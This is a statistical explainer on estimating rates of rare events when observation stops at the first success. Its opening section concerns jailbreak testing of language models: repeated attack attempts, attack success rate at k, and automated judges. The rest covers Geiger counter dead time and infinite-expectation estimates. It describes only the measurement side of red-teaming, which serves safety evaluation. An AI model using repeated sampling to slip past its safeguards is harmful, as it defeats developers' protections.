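# Estimating the Rate of Rare Successful Attacks When Testing Stops at the First Success

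## Rates, waiting times and estimates with no finite average

Developers and outside researchers test language models by attacking them with prompts meant to draw out something the developer has forbidden. Most attempts against a well-defended model fail, and many testers stop at the first success because a single example proves that a weakness exists. Estimating from such a test how often the attack would work over repeated attempts is harder. The same problem arises in physics, with detectors that stop registering events after recording one, and in engineering, with life tests that end when the first component fails.

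If a tester fails to break a model 499 times, succeeds on attempt 500, and then stops, the natural estimate of the success rate is 1 in 500, or 0.002. This estimate is reasonable but weak, because a true rate half or twice as large would produce the same record almost as often. Calculating how much less often requires a model of how successes arrive.

An attempt is one try at making a model produce a forbidden output, and a success, or hit, is an attempt that works. A run is one stretch of observation, such as a series of attempts on one prompt or one exposure of a detector. A cap is the most attempts, or the longest time, that the tester allows in a run.

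### Two models of waiting

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, whatever happened before it. For the first success to come at attempt n, the tester must fail n − 1 times and then succeed:

P(N = n) = (1 − p)^(n−1) × p

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number of attempts up to the first success follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. The chance of at least one success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises quickly with k. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 0.01, where one attempt succeeds 1% of the time and a series of 90 succeeds about 60% of the time, although the individual attempts are no more effective.

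This model assumes that the hazard, the chance that the next attempt succeeds given that all earlier ones failed, is always p. A tester who has failed 499 times is therefore as likely to succeed on the next attempt as on the first. This is a strong assumption, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe attacks that adapt to earlier refusals, or sets of requests that differ in difficulty. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on the randomness of such attacks, allows for differences in difficulty by giving each prompt its own p, but it still treats attempts on the same prompt as independent.

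The other model has no separate attempts. A detector beside a weak radioactive source registers events at an average rate of λ per second, and the risk of an event in the next instant is the same at every moment. The number of events in a time t then follows the Poisson distribution:

P(K = k) = (λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

Setting k = 0 gives e^(−λt), the chance that no event has happened by time t. This is also the chance that the wait T for the first event exceeds t, so T follows an exponential distribution with density λe^(−λt) and an average of 1/λ.

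The geometric model approaches the exponential one as attempts become shorter and less likely to succeed. Suppose the time t is divided into attempts of length δ, each with success probability λδ. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − λδ)^(t/δ), which approaches e^(−λt) as δ shrinks. For rare successes, the two models nearly agree. With p = 0.002, the chance of 500 straight failures is 0.3675, and the exponential formula gives 0.3679. With p = 0.5 and two attempts, the expected number of successes is also one, but the geometric model gives 0.25 and the exponential formula gives 0.37. Even when p is tiny, the models still differ in that N is at least 1, while T can be arbitrarily close to zero.

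### Likelihood and bias

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, read as a function of the unknown parameter. For the tester's record it is (1 − p)^499 × p. It is largest at p = 1/500, which is therefore the maximum likelihood estimate. At p = 0.001 the likelihood is still 82% of its maximum, and at p = 0.004 it is 73%. Even at p = 0.0002, a tenth of the estimate, it is a quarter of the maximum. High rates fit the record less well. If p were 0.05, the chance of 499 failures in a row would be about one in 130 billion.

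The same method works for continuous time. In an exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Probability and Statistics* (2022), five light bulbs with exponential lifetimes last 2, 3, 1, 3 and 4 years. Because lifetimes are continuous, the likelihood is a product of densities instead of probabilities, here λ^5 × e^(−13λ). Its logarithm, 5 ln λ − 13λ, has slope 5/λ − 13, which is zero at λ = 5/13, or about 0.38 failures per bulb-year. In both examples the estimate is the number of events divided by the total time or number of attempts observed.

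Cowan (2026), in a lecture for physicists, describes the usual way to judge an estimate, which is to imagine repeating the entire measurement many times and look at how the estimates scatter. The bias is the difference between their long-run average, called the expectation, and the true value. The light-bulb estimate is biased upward because it divides by the bulbs' total lifetime, which is random. Halving that total would have raised the estimate by 0.38, while doubling it would have lowered the estimate by only 0.19. Averaged over all possible sets of five bulbs, the estimate is 25% above the true rate. Cowan notes that there is generally a trade-off between small bias and small variance, so an unbiased estimate is not necessarily better.

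The bias of the maximum likelihood estimate also depends on the study's plan, although the estimate itself does not. Suppose a second tester decided beforehand to make exactly 500 attempts and got one success, on the last. The two testers' records would be identical, and so would their maximum likelihood estimates. But over endless repetitions, the second tester's method, successes divided by 500, averages exactly p, while the first tester's method of stopping at the first success and reporting 1/N averages more than p.

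### An infinite average of finite numbers

Some estimates have an infinite expectation, even though no study returns an infinite value. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with the St. Petersburg lottery. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and receives 2^n dollars if that takes n tosses. Half of all games pay $2, a quarter pay $4, an eighth pay $8, and so on. The $2 games contribute ½ × 2 = 1 dollar to the expected payoff, the $4 games contribute ¼ × 4 = 1 dollar, and every larger prize adds another dollar, so the sum grows without limit.

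Suppose a researcher who does not know this tries to find the average by simulation. In 1,024 games, one would expect 512 payoffs of $2, 256 of $4, and so on down to a single payoff of $1,024. Each of these ten groups adds up to $1,024, so the average comes out near $10. About a million games would give something near $20. Each doubling of the number of games adds roughly $1 to the typical average, but the running average does not rise smoothly. In 10,000 games there is about a one-in-seven chance of a payoff of $131,072 or more, which alone raises the average by at least $13. The running average then falls for a while until another rare payoff raises it again, and it never settles. As Chen and Wang point out, the average of independent draws from such a distribution tends to infinity, although it is finite at every step.

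Their other example, 1/U for a number U drawn at random between 0 and 1, looks more like an estimated rate. Half of the results are below 2, but the expectation is infinite because a U very close to zero makes 1/U enormous, and such draws are not rare enough to keep the average finite. A rate estimated as 1/T from a single exponential wait T also has an infinite expectation. The tester's 1/N has a finite one because N is at least 1, so the estimate can never exceed 1.

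Capping the results makes the expectation finite, but its value then depends on the cap. If every value of 1/U above 1,000 counts as 1,000, the average is 7.9; with a cap of one million, it is 14.8. Chen and Wang caution that such fixes can mislead, and they recommend rank-based methods when the mean may be infinite. The median of 1/U is 2 regardless of the number of draws. An infinite expectation is therefore a reason to distrust averages of estimates across studies, but it does not determine how close any one estimate is likely to be.

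### Runs without a success

*Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the handbook published by NIST, the US standards institute, describes two ways to stop a life test. Engineers usually fix the duration and count the failures. They can instead fix the number of failures and wait for them to occur, but the handbook says this is rare because managers dislike open-ended tests. Epstein and Sobel (1954), in *Some Theorems Relevant to Life Testing from an Exponential Distribution*, used the second design to estimate an average lifetime from sets of items watched only until a preassigned number had failed. Attacking one prompt until the first success is the smallest version of this design. If the number of attempts is capped, the run ends at the first success or at the cap, whichever comes first, so some runs end without a success.

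What happens to the capped runs afterwards makes a large difference. In censoring, the tester keeps them, as "no success up to this point". In truncation they drop out of the data altogether. Suppose a tester makes five runs with a cap of 100 attempts:

| Run | What happened | Censored data | Truncated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success at attempt 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Success at attempt 30 | 30 | 30 |
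| 3 | Success at attempt 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 4 | No success in 100 | More than 100 | Absent |
| 5 | No success in 100 | More than 100 | Absent |

With all five runs, there are 3 successes in 300 attempts, so the maximum likelihood estimate is 0.01. Applying the same formula to only the three successful runs gives 3 in 100, three times as much. An analyst who knows that the tester discarded failed runs can correct for this by dividing the probability of each recorded success by 1 − (1 − p)^100, the probability that a run succeeds within the 100-attempt cap and so enters the data. The estimate then falls to about 0.022. It stays above 0.01 because three waiting times give little information about the unreported runs. The correction can also fail. If the three successes had come at attempt 51 or later on average, the corrected likelihood would have peaked at p = 0, which is impossible after three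 successes.

*Censoring and truncation* (2007), a short note in the *American Statistician*, points out that censored and truncated data sometimes lead to estimates of very similar form, but that in other models the forms differ and each kind of data needs its own method.

Keeping the unsuccessful runs removes one source of error, but the estimate is still imprecise. According to the NIST handbook, the width of a confidence interval for a failure rate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of failures, regardless of how many units are tested. Five failures among ten units therefore give more information than two among a thousand. A tester who stops at the first success has the equivalent of one failure, whether it took 500 attempts or 50,000.

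### The record and the quantity

Before turning any such record into a rate, one has to know what the tester recorded and what quantity the estimate is supposed to measure.

A full record gives the attempt number of each success, the cap on attempts, and the runs that failed. Published results often give less, perhaps only the share of prompts with at least one success. The meaning of "success" also needs checking, because an automated judge usually decides it. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, to answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. Every request yielded at least one success under a judge that checked only for refusal phrases, but only half did when the judge was another language model with detailed scoring instructions.

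Judging errors matter most when true successes are rare. If 0.2% of responses are real successes, and a judge catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless responses, it will flag about 1.2% of all responses, and only one in six of those will be a real success. A tester who stops at the first flag without checking it by hand will usually stop at a false positive.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the estimate, a number computed from data, from the estimand, the property of the model or attack that the number is meant to measure. Its main example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which one attack method scored 0.89 and a rival 0.31 on the same model. The higher score in effect counted a prompt as broken if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the lower one used a single response per prompt. Since a prompt with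 a success probability of p = 0.01 per attempt breaks within 392 attempts 98% of the time, the two scores do not show which method works better per attempt.

The average p also doesn't determine the share of prompts broken within k attempts, which researchers call the attack success rate at k, or ASR@k. Suppose that 20 prompts out of 100 always break and 80 never do. The average success probability and ASR@49 are then both 0.2. If every prompt instead has p = 0.2, the average is the same, but practically all of them break within 49 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder form of this in two Llama 2 models. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, left the average success of a single response near 0.2 except at the highest settings, but increased the share of prompts broken within 49 responses. At higher temperatures, more prompts had a small chance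 of breaking instead of practically none.

*The Great Pretender* considers another quantity, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which matters for judging whether an attack is dependable. For p = 0.5 and five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 97% and the chance of five successes is 3%. A tester who stops at the first success never observes whether the attack works again, and so can calculate the 3% figure only by assuming that p is constant across attempts.

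## A Geiger counter that is blind after each count

A Geiger–Müller tube keeps working after its first event, but after every count it misses whatever arrives during the next fraction of a millisecond. The tube is a gas-filled cylinder with a thin wire along its axis at a high positive voltage. When a particle of radiation knocks an electron out of a gas atom, the electron accelerates towards the wire and frees more electrons. This avalanche produces an electrical pulse large enough to count. The electrons reach the wire almost at once, but the positive ions left behind are much heavier and drift away slowly. While they surround the wire, they weaken the electric field so much that another particle cannot set off a full pulse.

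Physicists call this period the dead time, τ. In a Geiger tube, the detector itself sets the dead time, and 100 microseconds is typical. In most other systems, the slowest part of the electronics sets it, according to *Pulse Counting Systems and Dead Time*, a set of lecture notes on nuclear instruments.

### Two models of dead time

Two simple models differ in what an event does if it arrives during the dead time. In the non-paralysable model, it has no effect. In the paralysable model, the tube still misses the event, but the event restarts the dead time, so the tube recovers only after a full τ without any events. Suppose τ is 100 microseconds and six particles arrive at 0, 60, 130, 200, 350 and 410 microseconds. A non-paralysable tube records the particles at 0, 130 and 350. A paralysable tube records only those at 0 and 350, because the particles at 60, 130 and 200 each prolong the dead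 time that began at 0.

If events arrive independently at a constant true rate λ, each model leads to a formula connecting λ with the recorded rate m. A non-paralysable tube that records m events per second is dead for a fraction mτ of the time. Events keep arriving at the rate λ during that fraction, so the tube misses λmτ of them per second. This must equal the difference between the true and recorded rates, λ − m, which gives

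λ = m / (1 − mτ)

With τ = 100 microseconds and 5,000 recorded counts per second, the tube is dead half the time, so the true rate is 10,000 per second. Since each count takes up at least τ, the recorded rate can approach but never exceed 1/τ, which here is also 10,000 per second.

The same bookkeeping does not work for a paralysable tube, whose dead periods vary in length. But such a tube records an event only if no other event arrived in the preceding τ, and the Poisson formula gives the probability of that as e^(−λτ). The recorded rate is therefore

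m = λ × e^(−λτ)

As λ grows, m rises to a peak at λ = 1/τ and then falls towards zero. The peak is 1/(eτ), so a paralysable tube with τ = 100 microseconds records at most about 3,680 counts per second.

| True events per second | Recorded, non-paralysable | Recorded, paralysable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 909 | 905 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,679 |
| 20,000 | 6,667 | 2,707 |
| 50,000 | 8,333 | 337 |
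| 100,000 | 9,091 | 4.5 |

Every recorded rate below the peak fits two true rates. A reading of 3,000 per second could come from 4,894 or 17,813 true events per second. This ambiguity is dangerous at the bottom of the table, where a paralysable tube gives the same reading of 4.5 per second next to a very strong source as next to a very weak one. *Pulse Counting Systems and Dead Time* reports that people have made mistakes by overlooking the higher rate. One can distinguish the two by changing the true rate in a known direction, for instance by moving the tube away from the source. If the count then rises, the true rate was beyond the peak.

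No elementary formula recovers λ from m in the paralysable model. *Statistical analysis and correction of the pile-up effect* (2025) uses the Lambert W function, the inverse of w × e^w, which has two real values in the relevant range, one for each possible rate. Larsen and Kostinski (2009), in *Simple dead-time corrections for discrete time series of non-Poisson data*, approximate the lower rate as 2m / (1 + √(1 − 4mτ)). At 1,000 recorded counts per second this gives 1,127, and the exact value is 1,118. The approximation fails above 2,500 recorded counts per second because it requires the square root of a negative number, although the tube can record up to 3,680.

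The choice of model matters more as losses increase. At 1,000 recorded counts per second, the non-paralysable correction gives 1,111 and the lower paralysable solution 1,118, a difference of less than 1%. At 3,000, they give 4,286 and 4,894. Van Esch (2018) says in *Multiple hits in wire chambers and other particle detectors* that the Institut Laue-Langevin, a research centre in Grenoble, accepts count rates up to the point where a detector misses 10% of events. For a non-paralysable tube with τ = 100 microseconds, that limit is 1,000 recorded counts per second, so the two models nearly agree within it.

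An analyst needs to know how the particular detector behaves. Jorgensen and Johnson (2026), in *Fundamental Bounds and Efficient Estimation for Dead-Time-Constrained Event Detection*, consider the non-paralysable model accurate for a common type of single-photon detector and the paralysable model particularly important for Geiger tubes. Real systems generally lie between the two. Some detectors fit neither model. Yu and Fessler, in *Mean and Variance of Photon Counting with Deadtime*, describe some medical cameras in which two overlapping pulses spoil each other and neither is counted. Usman and Patil, in *Radiation Detector Deadtime and Pile up*, call both standard models highly idealised and say that most users give little thought to whether they apply.

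The dead time τ often has to be measured. One method counts two radioactive sources, first separately and then together. If a non-paralysable tube records 1,667 counts per second from each source alone but 2,857 from both, rather than the sum of 3,333, then τ is 100 microseconds. This method needs care because it relies on a fairly small difference between large numbers. Another method follows a single short-lived source as it decays. Its true rate falls in a known way, so one can work out τ from the recorded counts and see which of the two models fits better.

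### Recorded events divided by live time

The corrections above relate long-run averages. To estimate λ from a single run, one can instead use the likelihood of everything the counter recorded. *Fundamental Recovery Bounds for SPAD Signals under Stationary Flux* (Dvir, Torem and colleagues, 2026) does this for single-photon avalanche diodes, light sensors that cannot detect anything for a fixed time after each detected photon. The same calculation applies to a non-paralysable Geiger tube.

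Suppose that the tube is live at the start of a run of length T and records k events, the last at time t_k. The wait for the first event is exponential, so an event at t₁ contributes a factor λe^(−λt₁) to the likelihood. After each event the tube is dead for τ, and only then does a new exponential wait begin. An event that comes a time g after the previous one therefore contributes λe^(−λ(g − τ)). Finally, once the tube has recovered from the last event, it records nothing until the end of the run, which has probability e^(−λ(T − t_k − τ)). When these factors are multiplied, the individual event times cancel:

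likelihood = λ^k × e^(−λ(T − kτ))

The quantity T − kτ is the live time, the part of the run in which the tube could record an event. The likelihood has the same form as the one for the five light bulbs, with live time in place of their total lifetime, and the maximum likelihood estimate is again a simple ratio:

estimated λ = recorded events / live time

If the run ends during a dead period, subtracting k full dead times would remove too much. The tube was not live at any point after the last event, so the live time is t_k minus the k − 1 earlier dead periods. Suppose a tube with τ = 100 microseconds records four events in a run of 1,000 microseconds. If the last event comes at 830, the live time is 1,000 − 400 = 600 microseconds and the estimate is 6,667 per second. If it comes at 950, the tube is still dead when the run ends, so the live time is 950 − 300 = 650 microseconds and the estimate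 is 6,154 per second.

When the run ends with the tube live, the estimate is k / (T − kτ), which is the non-paralysable correction m / (1 − mτ) with m = k/T. So the familiar correction is the maximum likelihood estimate, apart from the adjustment at the end of the run. Dvir and colleagues note that a sensor needs to report only the number of events and the time of the last one, because the earlier times add no information about a constant rate.

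Jorgensen and Johnson prove a similar result for time divided into short bins. If the rate is constant, the number of live bins and the number of detections together contain all the information in the record about that rate. Each live bin works like an attempt with a fixed success probability, estimated by dividing detections by live bins. Recording hardware often keeps only the detections. In a long run, this loses almost nothing if the detector is live whenever it is not recovering, since the number of live bins then follows from the number of detections. It can lose useful information if the experimenter also switches the detector on and off in response to earlier detections.

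The live-time estimate is biased slightly upward. In simulations, Dvir and colleagues found that the bias disappeared as the number of events grew, and they corrected for it with a term proportional to τ/T. For long runs the relative bias is approximately τ/T, or 0.01% for a one-second run with τ = 100 microseconds. The estimate's expected value is finite as long as the dead time is shorter than the run.

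Random error matters much more. The relative standard error of an unbiased estimate is at least one divided by the square root of the expected number of recorded events, which is 1.4% for 5,000 events. A stronger source gives more events, but a one-second run can record at most 10,000, so the error never falls below 1%. This minimum does not grow at very high rates if the counter measures times precisely enough, because we can still estimate the rate from the short waits between recovery and the next event.

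The recorded counts do not follow a Poisson distribution, so these errors should not be calculated as if they did. Yu and Fessler derived the exact variance of the count for a paralysable detector and found it can be well below the mean. With τ = 100 microseconds and 10,000 true events per second, a one-second count averages 3,679 with a standard deviation of 31, compared with 61 for a Poisson count with the same average. This smaller spread does not mean a better estimate of the true rate, because 10,000 events per second is at the peak of the paralysable curve, where the count barely depends on the true rate. Rates of 9,000 and 11,000 both give about 3,660 counts, less than one standard deviation below the peak.

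### When only the count survives

Many counters display a total and discard the times, so the likelihood has to include every arrangement of events that could have produced that total. A non-paralysable tube records at least k events in a run of length T if k exponential waits and the k − 1 dead periods between them, each of length τ, fit into the run. The probability of this equals the probability that an ordinary Poisson process with rate λ produces at least k events in a time T − (k − 1)τ. Subtracting the probability of recording at least k + 1 events gives the probability of recording exactly k, which is the formula Dvir and colleagues derive.

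Recorded events are at least τ apart, so a run of length T can contain at most T/τ of them, rounded up. When a run reaches this maximum, the likelihood is the probability of recording at least that many events, because the tube cannot record more. This probability keeps rising towards 1 as λ increases, so no finite rate maximizes it and the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite.

This is an example of saturation, in which the data give a lower limit on the rate but no upper limit. Unlike 1/U, the count-only estimate can be infinite in a single run, which happens when the count reaches its maximum. The maximum count has a nonzero probability at every positive rate, so the estimate's expectation is always infinite.

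This has no practical importance in a one-second run with τ = 100 microseconds. The maximum is 10,000 counts, and to reach it, the waits for all 10,000 would have to fit into the 100 microseconds left over by 9,999 dead periods. At a true rate of 10,000 events per second, the expected number of events in that much live time is one, and the probability of 10,000 has more than 35,000 zeros after the decimal point. Saturation becomes likely only at around 100 million events per second.

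A run of a few dead times is very different. If T is 250 microseconds, the tube can record at most three events:

| Recorded events | Standard correction, k / (T − kτ) | Maximum likelihood from the count alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6,667 per second | 6,060 per second |
| 2 | 40,000 per second | 26,200 per second |
| 3 | −60,000 per second | Infinite |

The standard correction gives a negative rate for three events because it subtracts 300 microseconds of dead time from a 250-microsecond run. For two events, the estimate is finite but too high because the correction ignores the chance that the run ended during a dead period. The chance of saturation, meaning three recorded events, is 1.4% at a true rate of 10,000 per second, 46% at 50,000 and 88% at 100,000.

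Runs this short occur in practice. Among other data sets, Dvir and colleagues analysed an image of a tunnel from light sensors with a dead time of about 110 nanoseconds and an exposure of about 250 nanoseconds. Each pixel could again record at most three events, and none recorded more than two. The maximum likelihood image was very noisy, even with the event times.

The time of the last event is enough to make the estimate finite. Suppose the three events in a 250-microsecond run came at 20, 135 and 240 microseconds. The live time is 240 − 200 = 40 microseconds, so the estimate is 75,000 per second. Without the time of the last event, the analyst can report only a lower limit. Three events would occur in fewer than 5% of such runs if the true rate were below about 16,000 per second, so rates much lower than that are implausible, but the analyst has no reason from the count to prefer 100,000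 to a million.

### Events that come in clusters

All of these estimates assume a constant rate and independent events. If events come in bursts, the non-paralysable correction usually underestimates the rate, because the tube is dead more of the time during bursts, when events arrive fastest.

Suppose a source spends half of a long run at 1,000 events per second and half at 30,000, an average of 15,500. A non-paralysable tube with τ = 100 microseconds records 909 per second in the quiet half and 7,500 in the busy half, an average of about 4,200. Applying the correction to this average gives about 7,250, less than half the true average. Correcting each half separately gives exactly 1,000 and 30,000. Correcting the average gives too low a figure because it assumes the tube missed events at the same rate throughout its dead time, but most of the dead time fell in the busy half.

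A run can be divided into shorter pieces, but the usual correction limits how short they can be. Kirchhoff, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Photon-Counting Deadtime Noise Model*, study lidar, which measures the atmosphere by sending out laser pulses and counting the photons that return. The correction requires a nearly constant rate within each time bin, but also bins much longer than the dead time, so that a detection in one bin rarely blocks counts in the next. A detector with a dead time of 30 nanoseconds would need bins of more than 300 nanoseconds, equivalent to 45 metres, and clouds can vary over shorter distances. They instead calculate how long the detector was live in each narrow bin, add this up over many laser pulses, and fit the rate to the photon counts and live times together. This method assumes that the same pattern of light returns after every pulse.

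Random clusters do not repeat in this way. Larsen and Kostinski describe them with the pair-correlation function, η(t), which measures how much more likely than usual an event is at time t after another event. For independent events, η is zero. If η(t) is 2, an event is three times as likely as average at time t after another event. In clustered data, η is positive at short times, so after each recorded event, more events are likely to arrive while the detector is dead.

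To see how large the error could be, they simulated about a million clustered events with a true average rate of 1 per unit of time and a dead time of 0.15 units. Right after an event, the chance of another was three times the average. The standard corrections gave a rate of 0.80 for the non-paralysable detector and 0.75 for the paralysable one. The non-paralysable detector had recorded a rate of about 0.71, so the correction recovered less than a third of the missing events. In a control simulation with independent events, the same corrections gave 1.00 and 1.02.

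Larsen and Kostinski then adjusted the corrections by estimating η just beyond the dead time and assuming that similar clustering continued inside it. This raised the results to 1.01 for the non-paralysable detector and 0.90 for the paralysable one. The adjustment needs event times, since a count alone contains no information about clustering at short intervals. The assumption about clustering inside the dead time cannot be tested with the detector's data, because it never records two events closer together than τ. For the non-paralysable case, Larsen and Kostinski used the average of η at τ and 2τ. They acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary, but argue that it is no more arbitrary than assuming no clustering in data already suspected of having it.

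## A counter read only by the time to its first event

An instrument can avoid dead-time losses by using only the first event after each switch-on, a technique called time-to-count. The electronics raise the voltage on a Geiger tube to arm it and start a clock at the same moment. The first pulse stops the clock. The electronics then lower the voltage, wait for the tube to recover fully, and repeat the cycle.

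*Radiation measuring apparatus*, a patent by DiIanni, Cooley and colleagues filed in 1983, describes an instrument that allows 1.5 milliseconds for recovery. It records waiting times for about 1.7 seconds, divides the number of pulses by the total waiting time, and updates its display every two seconds. The instrument does not record particles that arrive during recovery, but they do not distort the result because the clock is stopped.

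The advantage is greatest near a strong source. At 100,000 events per second, the paralysable tube in the previous section records only 4.5 counts per second. With time-to-count, the average wait is 10 microseconds and a full cycle takes 1.51 milliseconds, so the instrument measures about 1,100 waits in 1.7 seconds, giving a standard error of about 3%. The long recovery period also makes the tube last longer. DiIanni and colleagues put a tube's life at 10 billion to a trillion discharges. At 10,000 discharges per second, 10 billion would last 12 days, but with a 1.5-millisecond pause after each one they would last nearly six months.

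In effect, this instrument replaces an uncertain dead time with a longer but known one, and its formula is the live-time estimate from the previous section. Each reading is based on hundreds of waits at high rates, but on only one or two at one event per second. DiIanni and colleagues acknowledge that a single wait gives little confidence in the result.

### The average of 1/T

Let T be the wait in a single run. Its likelihood is λe^(−λT), which peaks at λ = 1/T, so the maximum likelihood estimate is 1/T. To find the expectation of this estimate, we multiply each possible value 1/t by the probability density of the wait t and integrate:

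E(1/T) = ∫ (1/t) × λe^(−λt) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

When t is much shorter than the average wait 1/λ, the exponential factor is close to 1 and the integrand is nearly λ/t. The integral of λ/t from a short time a to a longer time b is λ × ln(b/a), which grows without limit as a approaches zero, so the expectation is infinite at every positive rate.

As with 1/U in the first section, rare but enormous values make the expectation infinite. Waits between a millionth and a thousandth of the average occur in about one run in 1,000 and contribute 6.9λ to the expectation. Waits between a billionth and a millionth of the average occur in about one run in a million and contribute another 6.9λ, and each further thousandfold step down adds the same amount.

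Most individual estimates are much less extreme. The median wait is 0.69/λ, so the median estimate is 1.44λ. The estimate is too high in 63% of runs, falls within a factor of two of the true rate in 47%, and exceeds ten times the true rate in 9.5%.

Capping the length of the run does not make the expectation finite. Suppose the instrument stops at time c and reports a rate of zero if no event has occurred. This removes the part of the integral beyond c, which was already finite, but the integral still diverges near t = 0, where the waits are short.

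A real clock has a shortest interval, so the average estimate is finite, as it is for separate attempts, but it depends on the clock's resolution. If the true rate is one event per second and the clock rounds each wait up to the next microsecond, the average estimate is 13.8 per second. With a clock ten times finer, it is 16.1. More precise timing moves the average further from the true rate, although it hardly changes the typical estimate.

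The wait T is a better-behaved estimate than its reciprocal. It is unbiased for the average wait 1/λ, with a standard deviation of 1/λ. *A new test for random events of an exponential distribution*, a paper on radioactive decay, describes the mean of the measured decay times as a good basis for an estimate from a single event. This overstates the estimate's precision, because the true average wait could easily be several times longer or shorter than the observed one.

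### An exact interval from one wait

A single wait is enough to calculate an exact confidence interval. The product λT follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the value of λ. It is below 0.0253 in 2.5% of runs and above 3.69 in another 2.5%. In the other 95%, it lies between these limits, and dividing by T gives

0.0253/T < λ < 3.69/T

If the first event comes after 20 milliseconds, the estimate is 50 per second and the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 184 per second. The interval is wide, with an upper limit 146 times the lower one, but it excludes rates as low as one per minute or as high as 10,000 per second.

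The interval is finite in every run and contains the true rate in exactly 95% of them. The infinite expectation of 1/T does not affect this coverage, which depends only on the probability that λT falls within a certain range. Both limits are multiples of 1/T, so they also have infinite expectations. If T is short enough, the whole interval lies above the true rate. At a true rate of 1,000 events per second, this happens when the first event comes within 25 microseconds, which is one run in 40.

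Common approximations are less reliable with so little data. Hourdillé, Lallouet and Boilley (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis of the Uncertainty in Decay Lifetimes*, point out that most publications on superheavy nuclei use an approximate interval for the average lifetime. The limits of the 68% interval from n decays are the mean observed decay time divided by 1 + 1/√n and by 1 − 1/√n. With one decay, calculating the upper limit requires dividing by zero.

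*Mean Lifetime Measurements in Low-Statistics Experiments* (Miernik, 2015) instead includes every value whose log-likelihood is within 0.5 of the maximum. For a single wait T, this gives a range from 0.30/T to 2.36/T, which contains the true rate in 64% of runs instead of the intended 68%.

Hourdillé and colleagues also derive intervals with Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability distribution to the unknown lifetime. They start from Jeffreys' prior, which here gives equal weight to every factor of ten in the rate. The resulting interval with equal probability in each tail is the same as the exact one above, but the averages differ. After a single wait T, the distribution of possible rates has a finite mean of 1/T, while the distribution of possible lifetimes has an infinite mean. Whether an average is infinite therefore depends on whether it is taken over repeated data or over possible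 parameters, and on whether the quantity averaged is a rate or a lifetime.

### Adding more waits

With n independent waits, the likelihood is λ^n × e^(−λS), where S is their sum, and the maximum likelihood estimate is n/S. The sum has the density

λ^n × s^(n−1) × e^(−λs) / (n − 1)!

Multiplying this by 1/s reduces the power of s by one. For n of at least 2, the integral is then finite and gives E(1/S) = λ/(n − 1). The expectation of the maximum likelihood estimate is therefore

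E(n/S) = nλ / (n − 1)

With two waits, the average estimate is twice the true rate. With five, it is 25% too high, like the light-bulb estimate in the first section. Since the bias is a known factor, dividing by it gives an unbiased estimate, (n − 1)/S, for n of at least 2. For a single wait, this formula always gives zero, and no other function of T is unbiased either.

The variance of the unbiased estimate is λ²/(n − 2), so it is finite only with at least three waits. The variance involves the average of 1/S², which reduces the power of s in the integrand by two. With only two waits, this again leaves an integrand proportional to 1/s near zero, whose integral diverges.

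| Waits n | Average of n/S | Standard deviation of (n − 1)/S | Exact 95% interval for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | Not useful, always zero | 0.025 to 3.69 times n/S |
| 2 | 2λ | Infinite | 0.12 to 2.79 times n/S |
| 3 | 1.5λ | λ | 0.21 to 2.41 times n/S |
| 10 | 1.11λ | 0.35λ | 0.48 to 1.71 times n/S |
| 100 | 1.01λ | 0.10λ | 0.81 to 1.21 times n/S |

The interval improves steadily from one wait to two and three, with no sudden change when the expectation or the variance becomes finite.

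Radioactive atoms give data of this kind, since each decays only once and the clock starts when the atom enters the detector. Hourdillé and colleagues analyse three atoms of nihonium-278, an isotope of a superheavy element, that decayed after 0.344, 4.93 and 0.667 milliseconds. These times total 5.941 milliseconds, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the decay rate is 505 per second and the unbiased estimate is 337 per second. The exact 95% interval runs from 104 to 1,216 per second.

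Taken separately, the three atoms give estimates of 2,907, 203 and 1,499 per second. Their average is 1,536, which is three times the estimate from the combined data and above the upper end of the interval. An average of reciprocals like this has an infinite expectation no matter how many atoms one observes. One has to add the waits before taking the reciprocal, as DiIanni and colleagues do in their instrument.

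### When event times give a finite average

The infinite expectation of 1/T is a special case of a general result for non-paralysable counters that record event times. Because T now stands for a waiting time, let L be the length of a run that starts with the tube live. The tube can record at most m events in that run, where m is L/τ rounded up, as in the previous section.

The estimate is the number of recorded events divided by the live time, so it can grow without limit only if the live time can approach zero. If the tube records fewer than m events, their dead periods total at most (m − 1)τ, which is less than L. The live time is then at least L − (m − 1)τ, so the estimate has a fixed upper limit.

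If the tube records all m events, it is still dead at the end of the run, and the live time u is the sum of the m waits. This sum can be arbitrarily small, but only if each event comes almost as soon as the tube is live. From the likelihood that Dvir and colleagues derive, the density of u in this case is

λ^m × u^(m−1) × e^(−λu) / (m − 1)!

Multiplying by the estimate m/u gives an integrand proportional to u^(m−2) near zero. The integral diverges when m = 1, because the integrand then grows like 1/u, but it is finite when m is 2 or more, because the integrand stays finite. The estimate from one run therefore has a finite expectation exactly when m is at least 2, which means that the dead time is shorter than the run.

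Finite does not mean accurate. With a true rate of 10,000 events per second and a dead time of 100 microseconds, the average estimate depends on the length of the run as follows:

| Run length | Most events possible, m | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9 microseconds | 1 | Infinite |
| 100.1 microseconds | 2 | 71,000 per second |
| 150 microseconds | 2 | 18,500 per second |
| 250 microseconds | 3 | 15,000 per second |

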